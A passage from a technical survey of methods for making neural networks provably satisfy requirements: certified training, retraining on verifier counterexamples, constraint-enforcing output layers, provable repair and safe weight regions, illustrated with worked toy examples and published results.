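| AD-CERT | 79.21 | 65.08 | 53.69 | 35.84 |
| SortNet (a special design without ReLUs) | 67.72 | 56.94 | 54.84 | 40.39 |

At 2/255, mixing in attacks has added about 8 or 9 points of certified accuracy and 10 to 14 points of ordinary accuracy. At 8/255, however, the ReLU networks are within 0.6 points of each other in certified accuracy. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) found in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that results can vary by about half a point between random starts, so the ranking at 8/255 means little. When they tuned plain interval training more carefully, it reached 50.98% ordinary and 35.35% certified accuracy. They conclude that progress at large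 ε has stalled.

The published figures are probably too high as well. Researchers in this field commonly choose their training settings based on results on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues did the same to keep their results comparable. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 search with separate images for choosing the settings, every method did worse at 2/255.

AD-CERT lowers ordinary accuracy but makes robustness proofs possible. Its teachers, which have the same seven-layer design, reach 88.67% ordinary accuracy at 2/255 and 73.55% at 8/255, about 9 and 20 points higher than AD-CERT. But the verifier could not prove the teachers robust on any of the first ten images, even with 1,000 seconds for each.

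Much of the gap between certified accuracy and the best attack-tested results comes from factors other than certified training, such as network size and training data. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) reports a record attack-tested accuracy of 74% on CIFAR-10, for a network trained on 300 million generated images. AD-CERT's teacher for 8/255 is far smaller and reaches 41.99% under attack, against 36.69% for AD-CERT. On equal terms, certified training reduces ordinary accuracy much more than robustness.

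### Training on counterexamples

A verifier can also help without changing the loss. Engineers can repeatedly retrain the network on the counterexamples the verifier finds, paired with the correct outputs. Pulina and Tacchella built such a loop, NeVer, in 2011. Unlike certified training with a mixed loss, this loop ends only when the proof succeeds.

Wei, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Building Verified Neural Networks for Computer Systems with Ouroboros*, applied the idea to small networks inside databases and operating systems. One network predicts where a database stores the record for a given key. The training data contains only keys that exist, but a search may use any key. They require the prediction to be within 1,000 places of the correct position, even for a missing key. The correct position for a missing key is between its two neighbours.

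Each round of Ouroboros works as follows:

1. It trains the network on the current data.
2. It tests the network on counterexamples from earlier rounds and goes straight back to training if the network still fails them.
3. It runs a modified version of Neurify that returns several counterexamples from different parts of the input range.
4. It samples more inputs around these counterexamples and labels them using the property. If the property doesn't determine the right output, it adds a penalty like DL2's instead.
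5. When the network meets nearly all its requirements, training changes only the later layers.

Besides checking ordinary input and output limits, Ouroboros can compute bounds on the slope to prove that an output always rises with an input. It can also prove that a property holds on a given share of the input range, by dividing the range into boxes and adding up the ones where it has proved the property.

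| Network | Ordinary training | NeVer's loop | Ouroboros | Test accuracy, ordinary → verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database index | 34 s | 47 s | 47 s | – |
| Memory manager | 5 s | 175 s | 25 s | 86.0% → 87.6% |
| Query size estimator | 19 s | 114 s | 43 s | 88.9% → 88.0% |
| Storage delay predictor | 3 s | 90 s | 47 s | 96.1% → 97.7% |
| Bloom filter | 1 s | over 600 s | 474 s | 99.9% → 99.5% |

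The accuracy figures are the most encouraging result, since making the networks provable barely reduced their accuracy, and two networks even improved. The delay predictor had to satisfy the rule that a longer queue never means a shorter delay. This is true of real storage, so enforcing it probably taught the network something useful. Wei and colleagues also report that the ordinary networks got between 1.6% and 23.2% right on a second test set, but that comparison is weaker because the set consists of counterexamples that the verifier had found.

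A network with a proof can still perform worse than a conventional method. A Bloom filter checks whether an item belongs to a set and can wrongly answer yes. The verified network did this 2.2% of the time, compared with 56.2% for the ordinary network. But a conventional Bloom filter with no neural network did it 1.0% of the time, used a fifth of the memory and answered a single query almost 30 times as fast.

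### A robot that should not mop near children

In the networks above, the rules mostly agreed with the data. *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks* (Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin, 2024) tests a rule that often contradicted it. The network scores how suitable eight household tasks are for a robot, given 28 facts about the room. People provided the training scores. The rule required mopping to get the lowest score whenever a child was within 0.6 metres. About 2% of the examples had a child that close, and three quarters of those broke the rule.

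The verifier returns up to 50 counterexamples per round. For each one, the program finds the smallest change to the scores that satisfies the rule. For example, if mopping scores 0.6, carrying a large object scores 0.4 and everything else scores higher, the smallest change gives both tasks 0.5. The program then adds random noise to each repaired example to produce up to 20 more, keeps those that obey the rule, and retrains the network from new random weights.

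The runs ended with a proof for all 15 combinations of network size and learning rate, after 16 to 65 rounds. They took between 14 minutes and two and a half hours, and usually spent nearly all of that time on training. Error on the test data rose only slightly, from 0.059–0.066 to 0.061–0.067. An error of 0.06 means a typical score is wrong by about one point on a scale from 1 to 5.

Twelve of the 15 networks ended with an error of 0.066 or 0.067, whatever their size or learning rate. Networks that had stopped responding to their inputs could produce the same pattern. Zavatteri and colleagues don't give the error of a network that always returns the same scores, so we can't rule out that this happened.

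A second rule required that mopping with a person within 0.6 metres never score higher than mopping with an animal that close. Some runs needed only two rounds, but the slowest took 136 rounds and more than 14 hours, and its error rose from 0.06 to 0.161.

### When the loop never ends

Zavatteri and colleagues acknowledge that their loop could run forever even when a suitable function exists. They argue that this is unlikely because a large enough ReLU network can represent the function and, according to learning theory, a finite number of examples is enough to learn it. But the theory guarantees only a low error rate, while the loop stops only when there is no counterexample. The networks in their experiments also have a fixed size, so they may not be large enough to represent the function.

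The tent can get stuck even with perfect training. For example, if it starts at a = 2 and b = −4, the verifier might return x = 0.4, where y is 0.8. The closest output within the limit is 0.5, so the program adds the example (0.4, 0.5). Retraining gives a = 1.25 and b = −2.5, which fits all three examples but has a peak of 0.625. The verifier then returns the peak, and the program adds (0.5, 0.5).

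No tent of this form fits both new examples. If the verifier keeps returning the peak, then after n copies of (0.5, 0.5) the squared error is lowest at

a = (0.2 + 0.25n) / (0.16 + 0.25n)

This is about 1.10 for one copy and 1.002 for 100 copies. It is always above 1, so the network breaks the limit and the loop never ends, even though a = 1 would pass.

The problem arises because the program places the repaired outputs exactly on the limit. If it uses a target of 0.49 instead, the loop ends after eight copies. The noisy examples in the robot study probably help in the same way, because the program keeps only those that satisfy the rule, and many of them satisfy it with a margin. The extra penalty in Ouroboros avoids the problem by lowering outputs that are too high without giving them a target.

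A loop can also stall because the network is too small to satisfy the rule, because two rules contradict each other, or because the verifier keeps timing out.

### Controllers with proofs of stability

Zavatteri and colleagues mention that researchers also use the loop to train a controller together with a proof that it is stable. A stable controller always brings a system back to a target, such as a pendulum to its upright position. The usual proof needs a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. If each step halves the distance x to the target, V(x) = x² works, because each step cuts it to a quarter of its previous value.

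For a neural controller, the Lyapunov function V can be a second network. The property to verify is that V(next state) < V(x) for every state x in a region except the target. The verifier looks for a state where V doesn't fall, and training corrects both networks. *Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2019) used such a loop. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound* (Shi, Hsieh and Zhang, 2024) instead trains on computed bounds, and splits the regions with the worst bounds into smaller ones during training.

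These loops need no labelled examples, because equations for the system's motion determine the next state. The proof therefore applies only to systems that follow those equations, and a pendulum with more friction than they assume may behave differently. The proof must also show that the system cannot leave the region before it reaches the target. Close to the target, V falls by less and less, so even slightly loose bounds can't confirm that it falls at all. A practical proof may have to leave out a small area around the target.

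### Cost and reach

Most of the computing time in certified training goes to tuning and final verification. Kaulen and colleagues ran 300 training trials for each method and setting. Verifying the best MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 then took 1,311 hours, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Cutting the limit to 100 seconds reduced this to 208 hours and left the set of best networks unchanged. Kaulen and colleagues argue that the field should train networks that are quick to verify, instead of running verifiers longer to verify a few more images.

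Faster verification would also help once a network is in use, because certified training doesn't make a network robust on every image. A certified accuracy of 65% means that the verifier succeeded on 65% of the test images, and each new image needs its own proof. A proof that takes minutes is too slow for a car's camera system.

Larger regions would reduce the number of proofs, but interval bounds widen too quickly. For example, suppose a neuron adds up 784 pixels, each with a weight of 0.05 or −0.05. If every pixel can change by up to 0.01 in either direction, the neuron's value can change by up to 0.39 in either direction. If every pixel can take any value from 0 to 1, the neuron's value can vary by up to 19.6 on either side of its midpoint, and later layers widen the range further. Certified training therefore works best for small regions around single images.

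The networks in Ouroboros have at most 13 inputs, so proofs can cover their whole input range. For such networks, retraining on counterexamples may work better than training with a penalty on the computed bounds. Wei and colleagues trained a larger version of the database index both ways. Retraining on counterexamples finished in four hours, while training with the penalty had not succeeded after 24 hours.

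For images, the 8/255 results suggest that better losses may not be enough. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks are fundamentally limited at this perturbation size. SortNet does better because its design prevents any output from changing by more than the largest change in any pixel, regardless of its weights.

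## The case for networks that cannot break the requirement

SortNet's limit on how fast its outputs change needs no verifier, because it holds for every setting of the weights. Engineers can build many other requirements into a network in a similar way, usually by adding a fixed last layer that corrects any output that breaks the rule. *HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) contrasts this with verification, which checks a network after training. A built-in rule holds during training and after any retraining.

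### A cap on the tent

For the pressure limit y ≤ 0.5, the layer can replace the tent network's output y with min(y, 0.5). The proof takes one line and doesn't depend on the weights. With a = 2 and b = −4, the outputs at both training examples are still 0, and the graph is flat at 0.5 from x = 0.25 to x = 0.75. If later training moves a to 3, the flat part grows, but the limit still holds.

However, the cap can interfere with gradient descent. Suppose the data includes a third, correct example with output 0.3 at x = 0.5. The capped network gives 0.5 there, and small changes to a and b don't change that output. The loss therefore has zero gradient, and training never corrects the error. Without the cap, training would reach a = 0.6 and b = −1.2, which fits all three examples and stays within the limit.

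One remedy is to keep the cap and also penalize the uncapped output for exceeding 0.5. DL2's penalty has a constant slope above the limit, so it pushes the uncapped output below 0.5, after which the data loss guides training.

*Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (Schneider and Kuhn, 2026) avoids the flat part with a layer that moves every output to the inside of the allowed set instead of its edge. On the tent, one version multiplies min(y, 0.5) by (1 + y²)/(2 + y²), a factor that grows from one half towards 1. An uncapped output of 1 becomes 0.33 and an uncapped output of 2 becomes 0.42, so changing the weights always changes the result. However, the network can approach 0.5 but never reach it. The slope also becomes tiny far above the limit, at about 0.001 for an uncapped output of 10.

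### Rules about labels

*CCN+* (Giunchiglia, Tatomir and colleagues, 2024) describes a layer for networks that give several yes-or-no labels. It accepts any rule that combines labels with "and", "or" and "not". The layer goes through the labels in a fixed order and keeps each score within limits set by the rules and the earlier scores.

An example is the rule that a traffic light is never red and green at once. If the layer processes red first, it caps green's score at 1 minus red's score. If the network gives red 0.6 and green 0.7, the layer lowers green to 0.4. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector then reports only red, although green had the higher score. With the opposite order, it would have reported only green.

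Before training, a program must find rules that follow only from combinations of other rules. Suppose anything labelled "red" must be a traffic light, no pedestrian is a traffic light, and the layer handles "traffic light" last. If the layer had already accepted both "pedestrian" and "red", no answer for "traffic light" could satisfy both rules. To prevent this, the program derives a new rule, that no pedestrian is "red", which the layer applies earlier. The number of derived rules can grow exponentially.

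*PiShield* (Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues, 2024) provides this layer as a software package. People can train a network with the layer or add it to a finished network that they cannot change. On ROAD-R, ordinary detectors broke a rule in more than 90% of their predictions. Training with the layer made violations impossible and raised the accuracy score from 28.8 to 30.3 out of 100.

Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, use probabilities for whole combinations of labels instead of correcting each score in turn:

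p(y | x) = q(y | x) · c(x, y) / Z(x)

Here y is a combination of labels for the input x, and q is its probability before the rules apply. The factor c is 1 if the rules permit the combination and 0 if they don't. Z is the total probability of the permitted combinations, and dividing by it makes the final probabilities add up to 1.

In an earlier example, a detector could not tell the colour of distant lights and gave both red and green a score of 0.5. If q treats the colours as independent, each of the four combinations has probability 0.25. The rule that exactly one colour is lit allows only two of them, so Z is 0.5 and each of those two ends up with probability 0.5. The layer always reports exactly one colour, but it is wrong half the time.

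Listing every combination of ROAD-R's 41 labels would take too long. The layer instead compiles the rules into a circuit of sums and products, which calculates Z without listing the combinations. The time this takes is proportional to the circuit's size, and complicated rules can make the circuit enormous.

### Paths across a map

A newer layer outperforms both of these on larger problems. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) tested it on maps from the computer game Warcraft II. Each square of a map has a cost that depends on its terrain. The network sees a picture of the map and has to find the path with the lowest total cost from the top left corner to the bottom right.

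CASPER goes through outputs that can each take several values and, for each output in order, chooses the highest-scoring value that the rules still permit. If the scores are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 but only the first value is allowed, it changes them to about 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, with the first slightly higher than the second. Scores of 0.25, 0.55 and 0.2 would give the same result, so some of the gradient is lost here too. Konathala and colleagues restore it by adding a penalty on the squared distance between the original and corrected scores.

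The table shows the percentage of test maps for which each method gave a valid path and the percentage for which it gave the lowest-cost path. Konathala and colleagues removed any loops from the paths before checking them.

| Method | Valid, 12×12 | Cheapest, 12×12 | Valid, 30×30 | Cheapest, 30×30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 62.5 | 59.7 | 6.4 | 5.1 |
| CCN+ | 100 | 74.2 | timeout | timeout |
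| CASPER | 100 | 78.7 | 100 | 12.1 |
| CASPER, added only after training | 100 | 78.3 | 100 | 11.5 |
| CASPER, removed after training | 60.5 | 57.8 | 9.4 | 5.7 |

The semantic probabilistic layer exceeded the limit of five seconds per training example even on the small maps. In Ahmed and colleagues' own study, a network with the layer had found the optimal path on 78.2% of maps of that size, compared with 55.0% for an ordinary network and 59.4% for one trained with a penalty. The ordinary network labelled slightly more individual squares correctly (97.7% against 96.3%), but one wrong square is enough to break a path.

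The last two rows of the table show that adding CASPER to a finished network gives nearly the full benefit, while a network trained with CASPER does no better than an ordinary one on the small maps once the CASPER layer is removed. Training with the layer evidently taught the network little about what makes a path valid. Retraining cannot undo the guarantee, but anyone who copies the weights without the layer loses it.

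On the large maps, every path was valid, but 88% were not the lowest-cost path. Some may have cost only a little more. Someone who needed the lowest-cost path could instead have a network estimate the cost of each square and give the estimates to Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding such paths. The resulting path would always be valid, and it would have the lowest cost if the estimates were right. Konathala and colleagues leave such methods out of the comparison because the methods solve a different version of the task.

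CASPER's preparation time grows exponentially with the number of earlier outputs that the rules, including derived rules, tie to a single later output.

### Limits on numbers

Other layers work on numerical outputs. *Beyond the convexity assumption* (Stoian and Giunchiglia, 2025) introduced the Disjunctive Refinement Layer (DRL), which accepts rules that combine linear inequalities in any way with "and", "or" and "not". One of the paper's rules for artificial records of house sales is that a house in zip code 98004 or 98005 costs more than $400,000. The layer goes through the numbers in a fixed order and works out which intervals the rules allow for each, given the earlier ones. It moves any number outside these intervals to the nearest edge. As with CCN+, a program first has to derive the hidden rules, and there can be very many of them.

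Stoian and Giunchiglia tested the layer on five kinds of network that generate artificial records, each trained on five data sets. No record broke a rule with the layer. Without it, more than half the records did in 13 of the 25 cases, and every record did on the house data. They also trained classifiers on the artificial records and tested them on real ones. The layer improved the classifiers' F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, in 19 of 20 comparisons. Generating 1,000 records took at most 0.22 seconds with the layer, compared with 0.15 without it. Throwing away records that broke a rule usually made the classifiers worse, and on the house data it yielded no records in 24 hours.

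Min and Azizan's HardNet enforces linear limits on a network's outputs, and these limits can change with the input. For example, if the first output must be at least as large as the second at some input, HardNet changes the outputs (3, 5) to (4, 4), the nearest pair that obeys the rule. HardNet is fast because it uses a direct formula, but it accepts at most twice as many inequalities as there are outputs. *CAffNet* (2026) removes that limit. *Pinet* (2025) handles convex sets, which contain the straight line between any two of their points, including convex sets with curved edges. Few methods cover general nonlinear rules that involve both inputs and outputs. *ENFORCE* (2025) lists only two earlier ones, and Min and Azizan note that one of them, DC3, does not guarantee in general that the rules hold.

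A layer could satisfy a limit trivially by always returning the same allowed number. Min and Azizan prove that HardNet does not restrict networks this way, since a large enough network with the layer can approximate any continuous function that obeys the rules as closely as desired. But this shows only that good weights exist, not that training will find them. The capped tent can also fit the example at 0.3, but gradient descent still gets stuck.

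### Do the layers make answers better?

Designers of these layers usually report that accuracy improves. Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt (2026) got less favourable results in an independent test, described in *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*. They generated random tasks with ten input numbers and 15 yes-or-no outputs. Each rule required at least one of three conditions on the outputs to hold.

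They compared CCN+ with two alternatives. One trains an ordinary network and then uses a solver, a general-purpose program for logic problems, to find the permitted answer that changes the fewest labels. The other never receives the rules at all. It predicts the labels one at a time, taking the earlier ones into account. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with an ordinary network, in percentage points, and how often the two networks without a guarantee broke a rule:

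| Number of rules | CCN+ | Solver | One label at a time | Violations, ordinary | Violations, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | +1.02 | +3.86 | +7.48 | 10.46% | 1.12% |
| 45 | +0.02 | +2.90 | +6.16 | 8.68% | 0.44% |
| 60 | −1.58 | +1.60 | +3.14 | 4.04% | 0.00% |

The changes for CCN+ are within the margin of error. DRL did worse on similar tasks with numerical outputs. With two rules per output, its average error was 38% higher than an ordinary network's, while the solver's was 3% lower. With more rules, DRL's preparation step timed out.

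The fixed order probably explains part of the difference. Suppose the first of three numbers must not exceed either of the others, and the network gives 0.9, 0 and 0. DRL keeps the first number at 0.9 and raises the other two to match, a total change of 1.8. A solver would lower the first to 0, a total change of 0.9.

The benchmark favours the solver, though, because Buleshnyi and colleagues created the correct answers by running another network's outputs through the same kind of nearest-answer repair. Real traffic lights and house prices don't arise that way. The result for the network that predicts one label at a time is harder to dismiss, since it learned the rules almost perfectly from 3,500 training examples. That network still can't guarantee that its outputs follow the rules, and Buleshnyi and colleagues suggest adding the solver to it.

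### Networks that only rise, or never change too fast

Some requirements compare a network's outputs at different inputs, so correcting one output at a time doesn't help. One such rule is that a longer queue never means a shorter storage delay, which Wei and colleagues enforced by retraining on counterexamples. A monotone network satisfies such a rule by design. It has no negative weights on any path from the queue length to the output, for example because each weight is the square of a trained number. Since ReLU also never decreases as its input increases, a longer queue can't lower the predicted delay.

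The simplest version of this design, a ReLU network without negative weights, can only bend upwards, so it can't fit a delay that climbs quickly and then levels off. Networks that also take the minimum of several rising or flat lines can fit such a curve. For instance, min(2x, 1) rises to 1 and stays there.

Robustness needs a limit on the slope. If the tent's input changes by some amount, each ReLU's output changes by at most that amount, so y changes by at most |a| + |b| times as much. The network can be designed to scale its weights down whenever this sum exceeds the chosen limit. But the sum can overestimate the slope. For a = 1 and b = −2 it is 3, although the tent's slope is never steeper than 1. A network that keeps the sum at 1 or below and fits the two original examples can have a peak of at most 1/6, although a slope limit of 1 allows a peak of 1/2. SortNet avoids much of this loss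 by using a different kind of neuron.

With such a limit in place, checking an image takes one subtraction instead of a verifier run. If every pixel can change by up to 8/255, SortNet's winning score can fall by at most 8/255 and any other score can rise by at most the same amount, so the label cannot change if it leads by more than 16/255, or about 0.063. The design guarantees the slope limit everywhere but doesn't guarantee a large enough lead on every image, so SortNet, too, has a certified accuracy well below 100%.

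### Permitted but wrong

Building a requirement into a network is easiest when a program can check it from the network's inputs and a single output. ACAS Xu's property 3 qualifies because five sensor readings determine whether it applies. A layer could use them to raise the score of "clear of conflict" whenever the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The rule against mopping near children also qualifies, since the distance to the nearest child is one of the robot's inputs. Zavatteri and colleagues needed many rounds of retraining to prove that rule, while a layer could enforce it by giving mopping the lowest score. The rule won't protect a child whom the robot's sensors miss.

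Nobody can write a formula that determines from the pixels of a camera image whether a pedestrian is there. A layer can make the network's labels consistent with one another, but it can't check whether they match the scene. The die pictures that Flinkow and colleagues used in 2026 have the same problem. A layer can rule out seeing opposite faces together, such as 1 and 6. But if the picture shows 2, 4 and 6, the layer will still accept the wrong answer 1, 4 and 5, because those faces can also be seen together.

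In Konathala and colleagues' arithmetic tests, the network reads handwritten digits and gives their sum. The layer ensures that the sum matches the digits the network reports, even when it has misread some of them. If the network reads each digit correctly 99.5% of the time, it has only a 0.6% chance of reading 1,024 digits without a mistake.

Rules can even hide errors during training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) points out that a network can satisfy every rule while attaching the wrong meanings to its labels. Suppose a car must brake for a red light or a pedestrian, and the training data only record whether it should brake. A network that labels every pedestrian a red light and every red light a pedestrian still brakes at the right times and obeys the rule.

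A correction layer can also make a network less robust. The cap on the tent doesn't, because moving outputs to the nearest point of a fixed convex set never pushes two of them further apart. But if a pump shakes at pressures between 0.2 and 0.4, the output must stay out of that range. DRL would change 0.29 to 0.2 and 0.31 to 0.4, so a difference of 0.02 would become 0.2. Unless the whole design limits the slope, robustness still depends on the weights, and retraining can remove it.

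## The case for proofs that cover many possible weights

When robustness depends on the weights, a guarantee that survives retraining has to cover the weights that retraining may produce. Several groups have therefore dropped the fixed-weight assumption. Some solve for weights that make a property true, some prove a property for all weights within given ranges, and some bound every set of weights that training could reach if part of the data changed. They all face the difficulty described in the second section, that unknown weights multiply each other and the unknown inputs. They avoid it by restricting which weights may vary or which inputs they consider, or by accepting a looser answer.

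### Solving for better weights

The tent with a = 2 and b = −4 breaks the pressure limit y ≤ 0.5. If only a and b may change, we again need to check only x = 0, 0.5 and 1, which gives

a/2 ≤ 0.5 and a + b/2 ≤ 0.5

These conditions are linear in a and b, so a standard solver can find the pair that satisfies them with the smallest total change. That pair is a = 1 and b = −4, which obeys the limit but moves the output at x = 1 from 0 to −1. If we also require an exact fit to the training data, which means a + b/2 = 0, the answer becomes a = 1 and b = −2. This method needs no step size or balance parameter, and if there is no solution, the solver proves that none exists.

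The method works because a and b are in the last layer. Weights in earlier layers also move the bends, and repairing even one such layer of an ordinary network is NP-hard. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) avoids this by using two copies of the network. One copy keeps the old weights and determines only which ReLUs are on. The other copy computes the output with those on/off settings, and the repair changes one of its layers. The bends then stay where they were, and the output at any input is a linear function of the changes.

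The result is no longer an ordinary network, and its output can jump. Suppose the second copy of the tent multiplies x by 0.5 before the first ReLU and by 0.75 before the second. The output is then x up to the old bend at x = 0.5 and 2 − 2x beyond it. This fits both examples, but the output jumps from 0.5 to 1 at the bend. The method checks each bend from both sides, so it would reject this repair. It can still accept a repair with a smaller jump, which would reduce robustness for inputs near the bend.

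In their largest test, Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 weights, on 752 photographs of a kind that often fools such classifiers. The repair raised the share labelled correctly from 18.6% to 100%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 5.3 percentage points. Retraining the network on the same 752 photographs also got them all right, but lowered accuracy on ordinary ones by 13.4 or 15.4 points, depending on the settings. The repair took eight and a half minutes, while retraining took between one and three hours. The 5.3-point figure comes from repairing the layer that gave the best results on those ordinary photographs, so the comparison somewhat favours the method. The guarantee covers only the 752 photographs and does not extend to slightly altered copies of them.

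The ACAS Xu experiment did cover infinitely many inputs. Sotoudeh and Thakur took the network that violates property 8 and chose ten two-dimensional slices of its five-dimensional input space, each containing violations. They repaired all ten slices in 21.2 seconds. The repair also corrected 5,176 of 5,466 counterexamples outside those slices. It broke none of 5,466 other inputs that the network had previously handled correctly, while retraining broke 650 of them.

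Property 8 as a whole is still false, since 290 counterexamples remain. The method needs the corners of every straight piece of the network's graph. On networks of this size, existing programs could list those corners only in one or two dimensions, but repairing the full property would require listing them in all five.

Retraining sometimes generalizes better than repair, too. In a test on digits obscured by fog, the repair covered every image on 100 lines, each running from a clear digit to its foggy version. It raised accuracy on other foggy digits from 19.5% to 65.5% but lowered accuracy on clear ones by 5.9 points. One of the two retraining settings reached 79.5% on foggy digits and lowered accuracy on clear ones by only 3.2 points, but it gave no guarantee about the images on the lines.

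Later methods extend repair. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) bounds the values that enter the last layer for all inputs similar to a given example, rather than listing straight pieces. It then solves for last-layer weights that make the network treat those inputs alike. *Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models* (2024) adds a model that predicts what happens after the network acts, so it can handle requirements such as avoiding collisions. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) reports fewer side effects than earlier methods. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) proves, for networks with one hidden layer, that an edit has removed or preserved a skill throughout a region of inputs.

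### A box of safe weights

A repaired network still has fixed weights, so its proof no longer applies once those weights are updated. A proof for a safe weight region still holds after any update that stays inside the region. For example, the repaired tent has a = 1 and b = −2. If the limit is relaxed to y ≤ 0.6 and each weight may move by up to r, the highest possible output is (1 + r)/2 at x = 0.5 and 1.5r at x = 1. Both are within the limit as long as r is at most 0.2. Every tent with a between 0.8 and 1.2 and b between −2.2 and −1.8 therefore stays within the limit for every x from 0 to 1.

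Some weights can be allowed to change more than others. With a still limited to a change of 0.2, b can change by 0.8, because b has no effect on the peak. Any update is then easy to make safe, whatever data or training method produced it. If new training gives a = 1.5 and b = −3, we move each weight to the nearest edge of the box, which gives a = 1.2 and b = −2.8.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compute such boxes for larger networks, but the property they certify is weaker. They give each network a score φ on each example, such as 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. A region T around the current weights is safe if

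for every θ′ in T, the average of φ(θ′, x, y) over the data is at most δ

The statement holds for every θ′, but only on average over the inputs x. If δ is 0.1, every network in the region labels at least 90% of images correctly, yet some may mislabel every image of one rare kind. The tent's box, by contrast, guarantees the pressure limit at every input.

They find the box with interval bounds, applied to weights as well as to neurons. For a layer whose weights have middle W and half-width R, and whose inputs have middle z and half-width h, the half-width of the result is

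|W|·h + R·|z| + R·h

A weight of 2 ± 0.1 times an input of 3 ± 0.2 gives 6 ± 0.72. For a single image, the inputs to the first layer are exact, so the margin on each product in that layer is just the weight's margin times the input's absolute value. The whole calculation takes at most four times as much computation as running the network once.

A box that contains only the current weights is safe if the network is, but it allows no updates, so the program searches for a large box. Gradient descent widens the box, with a penalty that grows whenever the bound on φ exceeds δ. Accuracy changes in jumps, so the search uses the probability of the correct label instead, and a final calculation checks the box against true accuracy.

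The search kept finding larger boxes for 1,000 steps, but the boxes that best allowed the network to learn its next task appeared early. Later steps mostly gave more room to weights that hardly affected the output. The program therefore saves boxes during the search and picks whichever suits the new task.

Knowing what the next task will be helps even more. In one MNIST test, a network restricted to an ordinary box got only 20% accuracy on its second task. When the program used a few examples of that task to choose which weights to leave free and froze the other 82.5%, accuracy rose to 73%, with large differences between runs. Without such examples, the best average was 39%.

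### From a sample to an average

Nobody can compute the average over all possible images, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use N sampled ones and leave a margin. If φ lies between 0 and 1, the computed bound on the sample must be at most

δ − √(log(1/β) / 2N)

where β is the accepted chance that an unlucky sample makes the guarantee wrong. With 1,000 images and β = 5%, the margin is 3.9 percentage points. To guarantee 90% accuracy, the bounds must therefore show at least 93.9% on the sample. The formula also needs fresh images. If the same images guided the search for the box, the true average may be worse than the formula suggests.

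On Split-MNIST, a network learns the ten digits over five rounds, two at a time, and tends to forget the earlier ones. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained a small network with two convolutional layers and one dense layer, computed a box of weights after each round, and kept later training inside the overlap of all the boxes so far. They report accuracy comparable to standard methods for reducing forgetting, which offer no guarantee. Training for two rounds took about 43 seconds, compared with 16 for plain training.

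For Split-CIFAR10, they trained a larger network, ResNet18, on the first two categories and then retrained only its final part. The language-model tests restricted the changes even further. Five existing models turned each comment into a list of numbers, and they updated only a single linear layer that used those numbers to detect hate speech. After training the layer on one set of comments, they trained it on five others, and the box often guaranteed that the layer would keep much of its original accuracy. Accuracy on the new comments was sometimes slightly lower as a result.

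Retraining a whole language model can undo its safety training, which is part of the motivation for this work. These experiments never changed the language models themselves, so they don't show that a useful box exists for that case.

The main obstacle is depth, because interval bounds loosen with every layer. In a deep network, the early weights can hardly move before the bound becomes useless, so effectively only the last layers can learn. The bound is also loose because the method adds up the worst case for each image separately, even though the box may contain no single network that is worst for all of them.

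### When a program can list every case

The restriction to averages disappears if the inputs are few enough to list. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies the same boxes to networks that choose moves in small grid worlds. In one of them, Frozen Lake, an agent has to cross a grid without falling into holes. The engineer supplies a rule that marks unsafe moves, and a program lists every square with at least one unsafe move, along with the safe moves there.

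In each of those squares, the network must give its highest probability to a safe move. Anisimov and colleagues check this by bounding the total probability of the safe moves. If a square has k safe moves and their total exceeds k/(k + 1), at least one of them has a probability above 1/(k + 1) and every unsafe move has less, so the most likely move is safe. With three safe moves, the threshold is 0.75. The program searches for the largest box of weights in which the total provably stays above the threshold in every listed square.

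They then retrained the network on a second lake with holes in different places and tested it again on the first. The table gives averages over ten runs on a four-by-four grid. "Safe squares" is the share of listed squares where the network chose a safe move. "Safe attempts" is the share of attempts in which it never fell into a hole, whether or not it reached the goal.

| Retraining | Safe squares, old lake | Safe attempts, old lake | Success, new lake |
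|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| Penalty for changing important weights | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| Safe weight region | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first two rows show that an average can be very misleading. The unrestricted network was safe in 88% of the squares but avoided the holes in only 10% of its attempts, because one unsafe square on its usual route is enough to make an attempt fail. It never reached the goal on the old lake, while the network confined to the box reached it 90% of the time.

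The network receives an extra input that identifies the lake, which makes its success on both lakes less surprising. The box guarantees safety only on the old lake. On a grid this small, a few lines of ordinary code could use the same list to block unsafe moves on either lake, like the correction layers in the previous section. The box's advantage is that the network stays safe without such a filter. On an eight-by-eight grid, the restricted network remained safe on the old lake but did slightly worse on the new one.

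### Networks whose weights are random

In principle, a proof can cover a box of weights (a range for each weight) and a region of inputs together. Research on Bayesian neural networks, whose weights are random, does this to assess how likely a random draw is to give a safe network. *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) passes a box of weights and a region of inputs through the network at once. If every output is acceptable, the probability of drawing weights from that box is a guaranteed lower limit on the probability of safety.

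Suppose a and b are independent and normally distributed around 1 and −2, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The weights then have a 91% probability of falling in the box where each moves by at most 0.2, so a tent with randomly drawn weights satisfies y ≤ 0.6 with at least that probability. The larger box, where b may move by up to 0.8, raises this lower bound to 95%. The true probability is 97.7%, and adding more boxes would bring the bound closer to it.

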